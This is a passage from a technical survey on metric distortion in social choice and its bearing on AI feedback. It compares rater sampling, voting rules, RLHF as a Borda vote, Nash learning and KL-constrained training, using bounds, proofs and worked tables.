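The method works well whenever any two of the three people are close to the best option, y. Write Zᵢ for person i's cost for y. A proposer's favourite is at least as close to the proposer as y is, so it lies within 2Zᵢ of y. If both proposers are close to y, both of their favourites are too. If one proposer and the referee are close, the referee will accept the other proposer's favourite only if it is also nearby. With proposers u and v and referee w, the winner's distance from y is therefore at most 2α,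 where

α = min{ max(Zᵤ, Zᵥ), Z_w + min(Zᵤ, Zᵥ) }

The winner's social cost is then at most SC(y) + 2nα. Squaring this gives three terms, whose averages over the random draw are at most 1, 12 and 8 times SC(y)². The squared distortion is therefore at most 21, so the ordinary expected distortion is at most √21, or about 4.58.

This is a weaker guarantee on average distortion than one random rater's 3, but a much stronger one against very bad choices. A squared distortion of 21 limits the chance of a choice 100 times worse than the optimum to 0.2%, while an expected distortion of 3 limits it only to about 2%.

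The 4.58 figure may also be pessimistic. When people are points on a plane and each person's favourite option is located at their own point, Fain and colleagues show Random Referee's expected distortion is below 1.97, while methods that ask only for top choices can do no better than about 2. Their computer search suggests the true figure for Random Referee is at most 1.75.

A follow-up paper, *Concentration of Distortion* (2020), examines how much each additional sampled person reduces the risk, and bounds the averages of the ratio's square and higher powers. Brustle and colleagues report that here too, the chance of failing to come within a constant multiple of the optimum falls exponentially with the number of people sampled.

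### Protection against the unluckiest panel

A uniform draw can always produce a terrible panel, such as the earlier one whose ten members were all located at one option while the other 990 people were located at another. That panel's ratio of 99 would become 99,999 in a population of a million, so for a fixed panel size the worst-panel distortion grows in proportion to the population size n.

Such panels are rare, and they become rarer as raters are added. Brustle and colleagues show that with on the order of ln(1/δ) raters, there is a probability of 1 − δ that the social cost of the panel's choice is at most slightly more than three times the optimum. Each tenfold reduction in δ, the risk of exceeding that bound, therefore adds a fixed number of raters.

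Removing the risk altogether requires a different kind of lottery. Ebadian and Micha (2024), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, designed one called Fair Greedy Capture so that no large group with similar characteristics could end up without its share of seats. When k divides n, it works as follows:

1. Locate every person in the metric space.
2. Grow a ball around each person, all at the same speed, until one of the balls contains n/k people.
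3. Choose one of those n/k people at random for the panel and remove the whole group from the pool.
4. Keep growing the balls and repeat until the panel has k members.

Each person belongs to one group of n/k people, so each has a k/n chance of a seat. If k does not divide n, Ebadian and Micha split some people fractionally between groups to keep the chances exactly equal.

When ten of 1,000 people are on one option and 990 are on the other, a panel of ten is drawn from ten groups of 100. Nine of these groups form immediately among the 990. The last contains the remaining 90 and the ten dissenters, so at most one dissenter gets a seat and the panel always chooses the better option. At a 60–40 split, a panel of ten always has six members from the majority, so the ratio is 1, compared with 1.13 for a uniform panel. With three raters at the same split, the third seat is drawn from a mixed group,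 and the average ratio is 1.10 instead of 1.18.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove (Theorem 9) that the worst-panel distortion of Fair Greedy Capture is at most 127 for panels of three or more. If much of the population is close to the best option y, balls fill up there early and supply a similar share of the panel, which outvotes everyone else. The panel can therefore choose an option far from y only if a good part of the population is also far from y. The social cost of y is then high, which limits how many times worse the panel's choice can be.

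The published proof of the 127 limit uses the radius of a ball as its diameter, so it underestimates how far apart two people in the same ball can be. The limit may still be true, but this proof does not establish it. The argument can be repaired by counting people as close to y only if they are within a twentieth of the distance between y and the panel's choice, instead of the paper's twelfth, which raises the limit to 211. Much of the 211 comes from rounding in one case, a panel of five drawn from 21 people. In a large population, the repaired argument gives about 61 for three raters and 68 for ten.

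With one or two raters, no constant limits how much worse the panel's choice can be than the best option. A panel of one is a uniform draw from the population. For a panel of two, suppose everyone sits at 0 on a line except one person at 1. The panel may consist of that person and one of the others. If the two options are at 1 and slightly to the left of 0, the panel chooses the one at 1, which is up to n − 1 times worse for the population.

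Nobody knows how far the limit could fall for larger panels. For small panels, the limit can't be much below 5, because any method that did better on every panel could be turned into a fixed panel that contradicts Theorem 1.

The protection comes with little loss in average performance. According to Theorem 12, Fair Greedy Capture achieves an expected distortion of 1 + ε with on the order of ε⁻³ ln(m/ε) raters. The bound for uniform sampling has ε⁻² in place of ε⁻³, but Fair Greedy Capture did consistently better in the paper's tests on survey data.

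The first step, locating every person, is difficult for AI feedback. Caragiannis and colleagues suggest computing locations from known characteristics such as age or education, but the guarantee holds only if how much a person dislikes an output equals their distance from it in that same space. Two people with identical recorded characteristics would then have to dislike any given output equally. If demographics don't predict taste that well, developers would need to know what people think of the outputs before deciding whom to ask.

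## What changes when raters only rank or compare the outputs?

If raters only rank the outputs, or pick the better of two, even the best rule for picking a winner can choose an output with three times the lowest possible social cost, however many people vote.

### A tied vote

Suppose half the population prefers output a to output b, and the other half prefers b to a. A deterministic rule, which always picks the same output from the same ballots, has to choose one of them, say a.

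One arrangement that fits the ballots puts a and b two units apart, with everyone who voted for b at b and everyone who voted for a halfway between the two, very slightly closer to a. The average distance to a is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and the average distance to b is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, so the ratio is 3. If the rule had picked b, the mirror image of this arrangement would give the same ratio. So no deterministic rule based on rankings can have a distortion below 3. A coin toss would pick the worse output only half the time, for an average ratio of 2.

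With two outputs, majority voting never does worse than 3. Let a share s of the population prefer x to y, and let D be the distance between x and y. Each of these people has a cost for y of at least D/2, so SC(y) ≥ snD/2. They lose nothing if x wins, and everybody else loses at most D. The ratio SC(x)/SC(y) is then at most

1 + 2(1 − s)/s = 2/s − 1

The average cost of x is at most 3 times that of the other output if the vote is tied, 2.33 times if 60% prefer x, and 1.22 times if 90% do. A larger majority for x therefore gives a tighter bound on its relative cost, even though the ballots contain no numbers.

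### More raters remove only the sampling error

A larger panel estimates the population's vote more accurately, but the vote itself can mislead. The table shows the worst average ratio when a panel of k random raters decides between two outputs by majority. In the worst case, a share p of a large population sits halfway between the outputs and slightly prefers the worse one, while everyone else sits on the better one. If the worse output wins with probability q, the average ratio is 1 + 2q(1 − p)/p. (The calculation is not in the papers cited here.)

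| Raters | Most damaging share p | Worst average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close to 0% | Just under 3 |
| 3 | 39% | 2.06 |
| 5 | 48% | 2.00 |
| 11 | 55% | 2.04 |
| 101 | 56% | 2.40 |
| 1,001 | 53% | 2.72 |
| Everyone | Just over 50% | Just under 3 |

The guarantee gets worse beyond about five raters. A single rater may be an outlier. A thousand raters will almost certainly pick the majority's choice, but a narrow majority may hardly care while a large minority cares a lot. Small panels do better in that situation only because they sometimes pick the minority's choice by chance. If raters accurately reported how much they disliked each output, 175 raters would be enough for a ratio of 1.1.

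### Copeland's rule with a sample of raters

*Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2021) works out how many random raters are needed when there are more than two options and each rater ranks them all. Its first result uses Copeland's rule, which compares every pair of options by majority vote and picks the option with the most wins.

For every other option x, the winner w either beats x directly or beats some option y that beats x. Otherwise, x would beat w and everything w beats, so x would have more wins than w.

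Two majority wins in a row might seem to allow a ratio of 3 × 3 = 9, but a lemma of David Kempe's gives a better limit. If at least a share s of people prefers w to y, and at least a share s prefers y to x, then SC(w) is at most 1 + 2/s times SC(x). For a direct proof, let D = d(w, x) and E = d(y, x):

- People who prefer y to x have a cost for x of at least E/2.
- People who prefer w to y have a cost for x of at least (D − E)/2, because D ≤ d(i, w) + d(i, x) ≤ d(i, y) + d(i, x) ≤ 2d(i, x) + E.
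- People with both preferences also prefer w to x, so their cost for x is at least D/2.

These costs add up to at least snD/2, however much the two groups overlap. Since SC(w) is at most SC(x) + nD, the ratio SC(w)/SC(x) is at most 1 + 2/s. For majorities, s is at least ½, so the ratio is at most 5.

With a panel, the vote shares are only estimates. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the panel's share for one pair differs from the population's by η or more is at most 2exp(−2η²k). There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so with

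k = ln(m(m − 1)/δ) / (2η²)

raters, all the estimates are accurate at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Every step from the panel's winner then has the support of at least ½ − η of the population, and the lemma gives a ratio of at most 1 + 4/(1 − 2η). Order log(m/δ)/ε² raters are therefore enough for 5 + ε.

For five options and 99% certainty, this formula gives about 1,230 raters for a ratio of 5.5 and about 25,600 for 5.1. The panel may pick a different winner than a vote of the whole population would. Predicting the population's winner could take far more raters if that vote is close, but a close vote also limits the harm from a wrong prediction.

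Even with two outputs, any method that guarantees a distortion of at most 3 + ε with probability 1 − δ needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² raters. Suppose a share (1 − ε)/2 of people prefers a to b. By the formula for two outputs, people's average distance from a can be as much as 4/(1 − ε) − 1 times their average distance from b, which is more than 3 + ε. The method must therefore identify the majority's choice, and doing so when the margin is ε takes that many raters. For 99% certainty, a simple majority vote needs about 430 raters to guarantee a distortion of at most 3.5 and about 9,100 to guarantee 3.1.

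### Plurality Matching

Copeland's rule can't guarantee a ratio below 5, even if everybody votes. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, introduced Plurality Matching, which guarantees a ratio of at most 3 for any number of options. No deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a lower ratio.

An option x passes the rule's test if every person i can be given a partner j such that i likes x at least as much as j's favourite option. No two people may share a partner, but people can be their own partners. Gkatzelis and colleagues proved that at least one option always passes, and the rule picks one that does.

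The proof that such an option is at most three times worse than the best option y takes one line. If f is j's favourite, then

d(i, x) ≤ d(i, f) ≤ d(i, y) + d(j, y) + d(j, f) ≤ d(i, y) + 2d(j, y)

Everyone appears once as i and once as j, so adding this up over all the pairs gives SC(x) ≤ 3SC(y).

In the earlier ten-person example, option 2 passes. Persons 1 to 5 can have persons 6 to 10 as their partners, because persons 1 to 5 all prefer option 2 to option 3, the favourite of persons 6 to 10. Persons 6 to 10 can have persons 1 to 5 as their partners, because persons 6 to 10 like option 2 at least as much as options 1 and 2, the favourites of persons 1 to 5. Option 3 also passes, but option 1 fails because eight people rank it last. The rule therefore avoids the worst option, which has a social cost of 101, but doesn't determine which of the other two is better.

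Anagnostides and colleagues score each option by the largest share of sampled raters who can have suitable partners, and pick the highest scorer. They prove that on the order of (m + log(m/δ))/ε² raters give a ratio of at most 3 + ε with probability 1 − δ. The extra m appears because their proof estimates how the partners divide among all m possible favourites, instead of one vote share at a time. They leave open whether the number of raters has to grow this fast with m.

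### Are logarithmically many raters enough for 3 + ε?

Caragiannis and colleagues remark in their review of related work that order ε⁻² ln(m/ε) raters also suffice for 3 + ε, but they do not prove it. Theorem 4 doesn't cover this case because it assumes the panel finds the option with the lowest true cost for its members.

The remark is correct for expected distortion, however, and it follows from the same bound on cost differences as Theorem 4. (This proof and the next are not in the papers.) Let x be the option that a distortion-3 rule picks from the panel's rankings, y the population's best option, and A the panel's average cost for y.

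1. The panel's average cost for x is at most 3A, so its members dislike x more than y by at most 2A on average. By the triangle inequality, the distance D between x and y is at most 4A.
2. In most draws, the panel's average cost difference between y and any other option is within η times their distance of the population's. The population's average cost for x is then at most SC(y)/n + 2A + 4ηA.
3. In an unlucky draw, the miss can be as large as 2D, which adds at most 8A.
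4. The expected value of A is SC(y)/n, so the expected distortion is at most 3 + 4η + 8p.

Here p is an upper limit on the chance of an unlucky draw, given that any particular person is on the panel. The condition matters because a person who hates y makes A larger. But one member hardly changes the accuracy of a large panel, so p is still at most about m × exp(−kη²/2), and on the order of ε⁻² ln(m/ε) raters are enough. For five options and ε = 0.5, that is roughly 1,050 raters. The argument also applies to randomised rules and to factors other than 3. Brustle and colleagues prove a similar result for dividing a budget among projects. If a division is within a constant factor of the best one for the panel, it is also within a constant factor of the best one for the population, apart from a small additive error.

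Plurality Matching has a stronger guarantee. In the one-line proof, person i's extra dislike of x is at most 2d(j, y), but it is also at most D. If we cap each partner's contribution at D, a few people who are very far from y cannot skew the panel's average. Hoeffding's inequality then shows that order log(m/δ)/ε² raters are enough to keep distortion within 3 + ε with probability 1 − δ. For five options, a distortion limit of 3.5 and 99% certainty, about 2,440 raters are enough.

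The argument here fixes the distances before drawing the panel, so it doesn't settle the question that Anagnostides and colleagues left open. Their guarantee covers every set of distances that fits the population's rankings, even one chosen after seeing the panel. Fixing the distances first should be enough for AI feedback, since people's opinions of an output don't depend on who is selected as a rater.

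### What if raters skip some comparisons?

A rater who ranks five outputs provides ten pairwise comparisons, whereas in ordinary RLHF a rater may see only one of those pairs. Anagnostides and colleagues show that if at least a share α of people compares each pair, some rule has a distortion of at most 4/α + 1. For every pair, at least α/2 of the population is known to prefer the same option, so the two-step argument for Copeland's rule applies with s = α/2. The upper bound on distortion is 5 if everyone compares each pair, 9 if half do, and 41 if a tenth do.

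These limits are so high because the people who skipped a pair might all disagree with those who answered it. Developers can avoid this by assigning pairs at random. Five outputs make ten pairs, so assigning about 1,230 random raters to each pair would take about 12,300 people answering one question each. This would give the same guarantee of 5.5 as 1,230 people who rank all five outputs, assuming that raters make no random errors.

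A knockout tournament needs fewer pairs. It pairs up the options, drops the loser of each majority vote, and repeats until one is left. This takes m − 1 votes, because each vote removes one option. The winner beats every other option through a chain of at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ wins, and each win after the first in a chain adds 2 to the possible ratio. The distortion is therefore at most 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1.

| Options | Votes in a knockout | Knockout guarantee | Votes for all pairs | Copeland guarantee |
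|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 28 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 21 | 499,500 | 5 |

The whole population takes part in each of these votes. With fewer than m − 1 votes, the distortion has no limit, because at least two options would remain undefeated, and everyone might be very close to one of them and very far from all the others.

Raters can also save effort by naming only their top few options. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, proves that a deterministic rule given only each rater's top t of m options has a distortion of at least (2m − t)/t. If everyone names one favourite out of 100, the distortion is at least 199. Picking one random rater's favourite uses far less information and guarantees an expected distortion below 3. Kempe concludes that no method can combine low distortion, little communication and no randomness,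 though any two are possible together.

### The best current voting rules

Since deterministic rules can't beat 3, researchers have looked for randomised rules that can. In *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) found one that guarantees 2.753, the first to stay below 3 by a fixed amount for any number of people and options. In 2026 two independent papers lowered this to 2.5, *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) reached 2.1441, and Cai and colleagues reached 2.1248. No randomised rule that uses only rankings can guarantee better than 2.1126, so there is little room left for improvement. The main ideas in Cai and colleagues' analysis came from two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

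Many of these rules are based on a game. In the simplest version, called Maximal Lotteries, two players each choose an option and a random person decides which one is better. The best strategy is usually to choose at random with certain probabilities, and the rule picks the winning option with those same probabilities. It uses only the share of people who prefer each option to each other one. Its distortion is 3, the lowest possible with that information.

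Deterministic rules do worse with the same pairwise shares. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible distortion for such rules is between 3.1128 and 3.9312. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) improves these bounds.

Asking raters to choose among three outputs instead of two lowers the achievable distortion. In Cai and colleagues' version of the game for triples, one player draws two options, the other chooses one, and a random person picks a favourite from the three. The resulting rule has a distortion of 7/3, or about 2.33, and requires only data on how often each option is the favourite in each group of three.

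The next table compares the guarantees when the entire population takes part.

| What people report | Deterministic rules | Randomised rules |
|---|---|---|
| Full rankings | 3, the best possible | 2.1248; the limit is at least 2.1126 |
| Favourite in each group of three | At most 3.9312 | 7/3, the best possible |
| Better option in each pair | Between 3.1128 and 3.9312 (2025 bounds) | 3, the best possible |
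| Overall favourite only | 2m − 1, the best possible | 3 − 2/m, the best possible |

A chatbot can give different replies to the same prompt, so a developer who doesn't want to leave a decision about its behaviour to chance could use a lottery to set how often it gives each reply. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, prove that for any rankings, some lottery over just two options has a distortion below 3. The improvement they can guarantee in general is extremely small, but if half the population shares a favourite, a suitable lottery achieves a distortion of 7/3.

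These figures are worst cases over every possible set of ballots. For a given set of ballots, a linear program can find each option's worst ratio over all distances consistent with those ballots. When Anagnostides and colleagues did this for the Eurovision finals of 2004 to 2008, treating each country as one voter, the winners' ratios were between 1.18 and 1.41. A developer could run the same calculation on a panel's rankings, although it would not account for people outside the panel.

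### Asking how strongly raters prefer an output

In the tied vote at the start of this section, the people located at b strongly prefer it, while the people in the middle barely prefer a. One extra bit of information from each person, such as whether their preference is strong or weak, would break the tie.

In *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026) study rankings in which people can mark a preference as strong. A mark means that the person's distance to the preferred option is at most θ times their distance to the next one, for some fixed θ between 0 and 1. If people must mark every preference that qualifies, a deterministic rule can achieve a distortion below 3, especially when everyone has a strong preference near the top of their ranking.

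The possible gain is smaller when there are more options. Abbaszadeh and colleagues prove that the distortion is at least

1 + 2 max{θ, (1 − θʰ)/(1 + θʰ)}

where h is m/2, rounded down. Even with the most favourable θ, this is 1.83 for two options, 2.09 for five and 2.41 for ten. A finer scale would provide more information. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) analyses ballots with any number of cut-offs for the strength of a preference, and considers one to three of them realistic.

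If marking is voluntary, the guarantee goes back to 3. The people on b might not mark their preference, and their ballots would then look the same as in the original tie. A "much better" button therefore improves the worst case only if raters use it every time it applies and all mean the same thing by it.

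## Do more raters help when each gives one noisy comparison?

More raters help by averaging out the randomness in people's choices. But some loss remains even with infinitely many raters, because a choice between two outputs doesn't show how strongly the person feels.

The rankings in the previous section were complete and free of error. In ordinary RLHF data, many raters each compare only a few pairs of outputs, sometimes just one, and their choices are partly random. Developers then fit one Bradley–Terry reward model to the pooled answers, usually ignoring which rater gave each answer.

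### Measuring the loss in utility

Gölz and colleagues study this kind of data without assuming a metric. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every output, and picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The number β measures how sharply choices follow utility. At β = 5, a person who gets a utility of 1 from one output and 0 from the other picks the worse one 0.7% of the time. If the difference is only 0.1, this rises to 38%.

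Distortion here is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the method's choice, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that, in that worst case, people get on average half the benefit they could have had. These ratios can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, which are ratios of total dislike.

### Different populations, identical data

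Suppose β = 5 and a population chooses between outputs a and b. (The numbers are a worked case of Gölz and colleagues' construction.)

| Group | Share | Utility of a | Utility of b | Chance of choosing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans of a | 19.9% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Everyone else | 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 | 37.8% |
| Whole population | 100% | 0.199 on average | 0.080 on average | 50% |

Output a is about 2.5 times as good as b on average, but the comparisons are tied. If we swap the labels, b becomes the better output and the comparisons are still tied. Even with a billion comparisons, a developer could not tell which population had produced them, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

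This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out. The fans' preference is ten times as strong as everyone else's, but their chance of choosing *a* is only four times as far from 50%. Halpern and colleagues point out that populations with different average utilities can produce the same data unless the chance of choosing an output rises in a straight line with the difference in utility.

A coin toss between a and b would reduce the ratio in this example to 1.43, but randomising helps less when there are more outputs. Gölz and colleagues consider a case with many outputs like b and only one like a, where every pair is tied. With 100 outputs, a random pick selects a only 1% of the time, and the ratio is back up to about 2.45.

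### The smallest possible loss

If everyone else's utility for b shrinks towards zero, and the share of fans shrinks with it so that the vote stays tied, the ratio rises to

(β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

This distortion is about 2.53 at β = 5. When each rater gives one comparison and there are many outputs, no method can guarantee a lower distortion, however many raters take part.

The same number is also the most that can go wrong if the chosen output x wins at least half of its comparisons with the best output, y. The Bradley–Terry curve is steepest in the middle, and a person's chance of choosing x is at most

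½ + (β/4)u(x) − (σ(β) − ½)u(y)

The population average of this must be at least ½, because x wins at least half the time. So the average utility of y is at most (β/4)/(σ(β) − ½) times that of x, which is another way of writing the formula above.

The next table shows how this floor depends on β. Its last column gives the number of raters needed for a majority vote between two outputs, with one comparison each. With that many raters, the expected average utility is at most 0.01 below what the floor guarantees. (This column comes from combining the inequality above with Hoeffding's inequality, and is not in the papers.)

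| β | Chance of choosing an output worth 0 over one worth 1 | Floor on distortion | Raters for two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 14,700 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 3,700 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 590 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 150 |

Noisier choices require more raters but lead to a smaller unavoidable loss. The noise helps because people make more mistakes when they care less, so the vote shares contain some information about how strong people's preferences are. As β grows, people make almost no mistakes and this information disappears.

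Nobody knows the right β for real raters, and it may differ between people. Gölz and colleagues suggest about 4.6, at which a rater has a 1% chance of choosing the worst possible output over the best. The floor is then 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

The sampling error in the table is an absolute amount of utility, not a percentage of the optimum. If every output is nearly worthless to nearly everyone, raters' choices are almost random, and no fixed number of raters can reliably find the slightly better output. The ratio may then be large even though the loss in utility is very small.

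With more outputs, each pair gets a smaller share of the comparisons. In Gölz and colleagues' bound for the best method they study, the number of raters needed to keep the error constant grows roughly with the square of the number of outputs, if all outputs appear equally often. Ten times as many outputs would require about a hundred times as many raters. The logarithmic growth in the main theorem assumed that every rater judges every output.

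### Standard training as a Borda vote

An output's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random rival from the comparison data. Halpern and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by this score, given unlimited data and a separate reward for each output. At the best fit, each output's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so an output with a higher Borda score also has a higher reward.

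If nothing limits how far training can change the model, RLHF therefore trains it to always produce the Borda winner. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion in this analysis.

An output's Borda score depends on how often each rival appears in the comparisons. Suppose outputs a and b are tied, and c very narrowly beats b. If nearly all the comparisons involve b, c gets the highest score, although the data contain few direct comparisons between a and c. Gölz and colleagues use an example like this to show that Borda's distortion is always above the floor. At β = 5, their formula gives a distortion of at least 3.48.

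Their upper bound at β = 5 was 6.42. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) reduced it to exactly twice the floor, or 5.07, for any number of outputs, and proved the same limit for Copeland's rule. The Copeland result is relevant to training because some developers replace the raters' answers for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this makes the fit behave like Copeland's rule.

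### Nash learning as a maximal lottery

Nash learning from human feedback searches for a model whose outputs win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted model. For a single prompt, this is the Maximal Lotteries rule from the previous section. The method doesn't reduce the comparisons to one reward per output.

The best permitted model is one of those other models, so Nash learning's outputs win against it at least half the time. The inequality above then bounds distortion by 2.53 at β = 5. No method can guarantee lower distortion from one comparison per rater, so Nash learning is optimal by this measure.

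Part of its advantage comes from being allowed to randomise. For large β, the floor is about 0.5β, but Alipour and Goyal show that deterministic rules can't do better than about 0.625β if they use only the share of people who prefer one output to the other in each pair, rounded to a fixed precision.

### What happens when training must stay close to the starting model?

Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from the starting model. They measure the drift by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the new model often produces outputs that the starting model rarely would. Gölz and colleagues therefore compare the model each method produces with the best model that drifts no further.

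Nash learning still guarantees a distortion of at most 2.53, but the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. The following example, again at β = 5, adapts one from the paper.

| Output | Utility for 2.5% of people | Utility for the other 97.5% | Average utility | Share preferring it to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.195 | 3.0% |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.025 | 3.1% |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.975 | |

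In a direct comparison, a beats b 71% of the time. But suppose c appears in the data at least 400 times as often as a or b. The reward model then scores a and b almost entirely on their rare wins against c. Because b has slightly more of those wins, it gets a higher reward than a.

This would be harmless if training could move the model to c, which has the highest reward and is also the best output. But suppose the starting model produces a and b equally often and almost never produces c. A tight limit on drift then keeps the model from moving to c, and standard training moves it to b instead of a, which is the better output. The ratio is 0.195/0.025, or 7.8. A similar example with β = 10 has a ratio of over 600.

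### The defence of standard training

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue that this exponential loss is not a basic property of RLHF. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both this reply and the original paper. The two papers differ mainly in their assumptions about the comparison data. The original result allows raters to compare outputs drawn from a very different distribution than the starting model's, while the bound in the reply includes a measure of this mismatch.

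Oko and colleagues analyse RLHF with clipped rewards, which are rewards kept within fixed limits. For a representative range of drift penalties, they find a distortion of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. Here B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the starting model. If the two distributions match, the distortion is of order β, the same order as the floor.

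The example above shows why matching helps. If raters compared outputs drawn from the starting model, they would hardly ever see c. Nearly all the informative comparisons would be between a and b, a would win 71% of them, and the reward model would rank a first.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and in Gölz and colleagues' proof it is extreme. Their argument requires the starting model to produce c with a probability below e^(−2e^β), which is about 10⁻¹²⁹ at β = 5. B is then at least 2e^β, or about 297, so a bound of order βB is itself exponential in β. The two results are therefore consistent. (Neither paper's published summary makes this calculation.)

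But B can be large in practice because a text's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. If another model wrote the outputs that raters compared, and it gave each token a 10% higher probability than the starting model does, the log ratio for a 500-token output is about 48. Developers who want the reply's more favourable guarantee should ask raters to compare outputs from the model they are about to train. Reusing comparisons of other models' outputs is cheaper but could make B much larger.

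The reply makes standard training look much better, but not equal to Nash learning. "Of order β" leaves out a constant, and Gölz and colleagues' lower bound of 3.48 at β = 5 still applies when the distributions match.

They also prove that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited, even at a fixed β, if developers don't draw the two outputs in a pair independently. They see this as a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' choices between two chatbots' replies. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, so the pairings aren't independent, and the top-ranked chatbot may not be the most useful to people on average.

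### Noisy comparisons when dislikes are distances

Goyal and Sarmasarkar keep the metric assumption and add noise. In their main model, the chance that a person prefers x to y depends on the ratio of the two distances:

1 / (1 + (d(i, x)/d(i, y))^θ)

This is a Bradley–Terry model in which utility is minus the logarithm of distance and θ plays the role of β. If y is twice as far from someone as x is, they choose x 80% of the time at θ = 2 and 94% of the time at θ = 4.

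At θ = 2, the worst distortion of a majority vote between two outputs falls from 3 to about 1.41 for a very large population. It falls because people almost exactly midway between the outputs now split their votes about evenly, whereas without noise they can all vote for the worse one. To produce a tie, the adversary has to put 59% of the population 71% of the way towards the worse output, where that output is not nearly as bad for them as it would be at the midpoint.

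With more than two outputs, Copeland's rule has a distortion of at most 2 at θ = 2, compared with 5 without noise. Borda's distortion, and therefore that of standard training with no limit on drift, stays below a constant when θ is at most 2, but for larger θ it grows in proportion to m^(1 − 2/θ), where m is the number of outputs. At θ = 4, a hundred times as many outputs could make the distortion about ten times as large. In the utility model, Borda's limit didn't depend on the number of outputs. So whether standard training's distortion grows with the number of outputs depends on which model describes people better, and on how noisy their comparisons are.

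Noise weakens the guarantee most for a single rater. One random rater's true favourite has an expected distortion below 3. With noise at θ = 2 and 101 outputs, the distortion of the rater's reported favourite can be at least 6, and it grows with the number of outputs. A single rater can easily misjudge one output out of a hundred, so the case for asking more people is strong here.

### Asking each rater for more

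Extra comparisons from the same rater can reveal what pooled comparisons hide. Return to the population with 19.9% fans of a, and add a third output that everyone values exactly as much as b. All three pairs are tied. But suppose raters pick their favourite of the three, with chances proportional to e^(βu), the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model. Output a is then the favourite of 38% of raters, and the other two get 31% each. The fans nearly always choose a, while everyone else divides their choices among all three. (This calculation is not in the papers.)

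Developers can lose this information again when they process the data. If each rater ranks the three outputs and developers split the rankings into pairwise comparisons, as they often do, the pooled pairs are tied again. Gölz and colleagues show that the floor of 2.53 still applies to any method that rarely picks an output that loses to every other output, however many comparisons each rater gives. Borda and Nash learning are two such methods. In the worst case, the best output narrowly loses every pairwise vote, so these methods reject it.

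To do better, a method has to track which answers came from the same rater. Halpern and colleagues describe research in which two comparisons per rater are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences, provided that utilities are linear in known features of the outputs and some further conditions hold. Another result shows that almost as much can be learned by asking raters to pick the best of three outputs. Response times may also help, since they can indicate how strong a preference is.

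How developers use the extra answers matters a lot. Choosing the output that the most raters name as their favourite would be a mistake, because similar outputs split their supporters' votes. Alipour and Goyal's lower bound for this rule is about 73 at β = 5 when there are at least 149 outputs. If developers knew each person's utilities exactly, they could choose the output with the highest average utility. They need only the differences between each person's utilities to do this, and they could estimate those differences from enough independent comparisons by the same person. But repeating a question may not give an independent answer, because people tend to remember and repeat what they said.

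## Does the guarantee survive when judgements are not distances?

The guarantee survives in part. If raters score outputs on a fixed scale, a few hundred of them can find an output whose average score is close to the best, whether or not the scores behave like distances. Guarantees about ratios depend more on the triangle inequality. When it holds only approximately, a small panel's choice is still within a constant factor of the best on average, but the near-perfect 1 + ε guarantee can fail for any panel that leaves out most of the population.

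### Rankings always fit some metric

Suppose each rater ranks five outputs. Set the distance from each rater to their favourite output to 1, to the next to 1.25, and so on up to 2 for the last. Set the distance between any two raters, and between any two outputs, to 1. Every distance is then between 1 and 2, so a route through a third point has length at least 2 and is never shorter than the direct one. The triangle inequality therefore holds whatever the rankings are. Anagnostides and colleagues note that this is also true of incomplete rankings, as long as no rater's preferences form a cycle.

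So ranking data can't provide evidence for or against the metric assumption. Take the earlier tied vote between outputs a and b. In every metric that fits the ballots, a is at most three times as bad as b. But the same ballots also fit a population in which b's supporters have a cost of 1,000 for a and 0 for b, while a's supporters have a cost of 0 for a and 1 for b. In that population, a is 1,000 times as bad as b. A voting rule's factor of 3 is guaranteed to hold for people's true costs only if those costs are distances.

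A metric that fits the rankings may also need many dimensions. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, a 2022 survey, describes how to fit any rankings of m options into ordinary Euclidean space with m − 1 dimensions, by putting the options at the corners of a simplex (a triangle for three options, a tetrahedron for four). Fewer dimensions may not be enough. On a line, the middle of three options is never the furthest from anybody, so no line can fit the rankings if each option is somebody's last choice. If 20 people ranked three options at random, that would happen 99.9% of the time.

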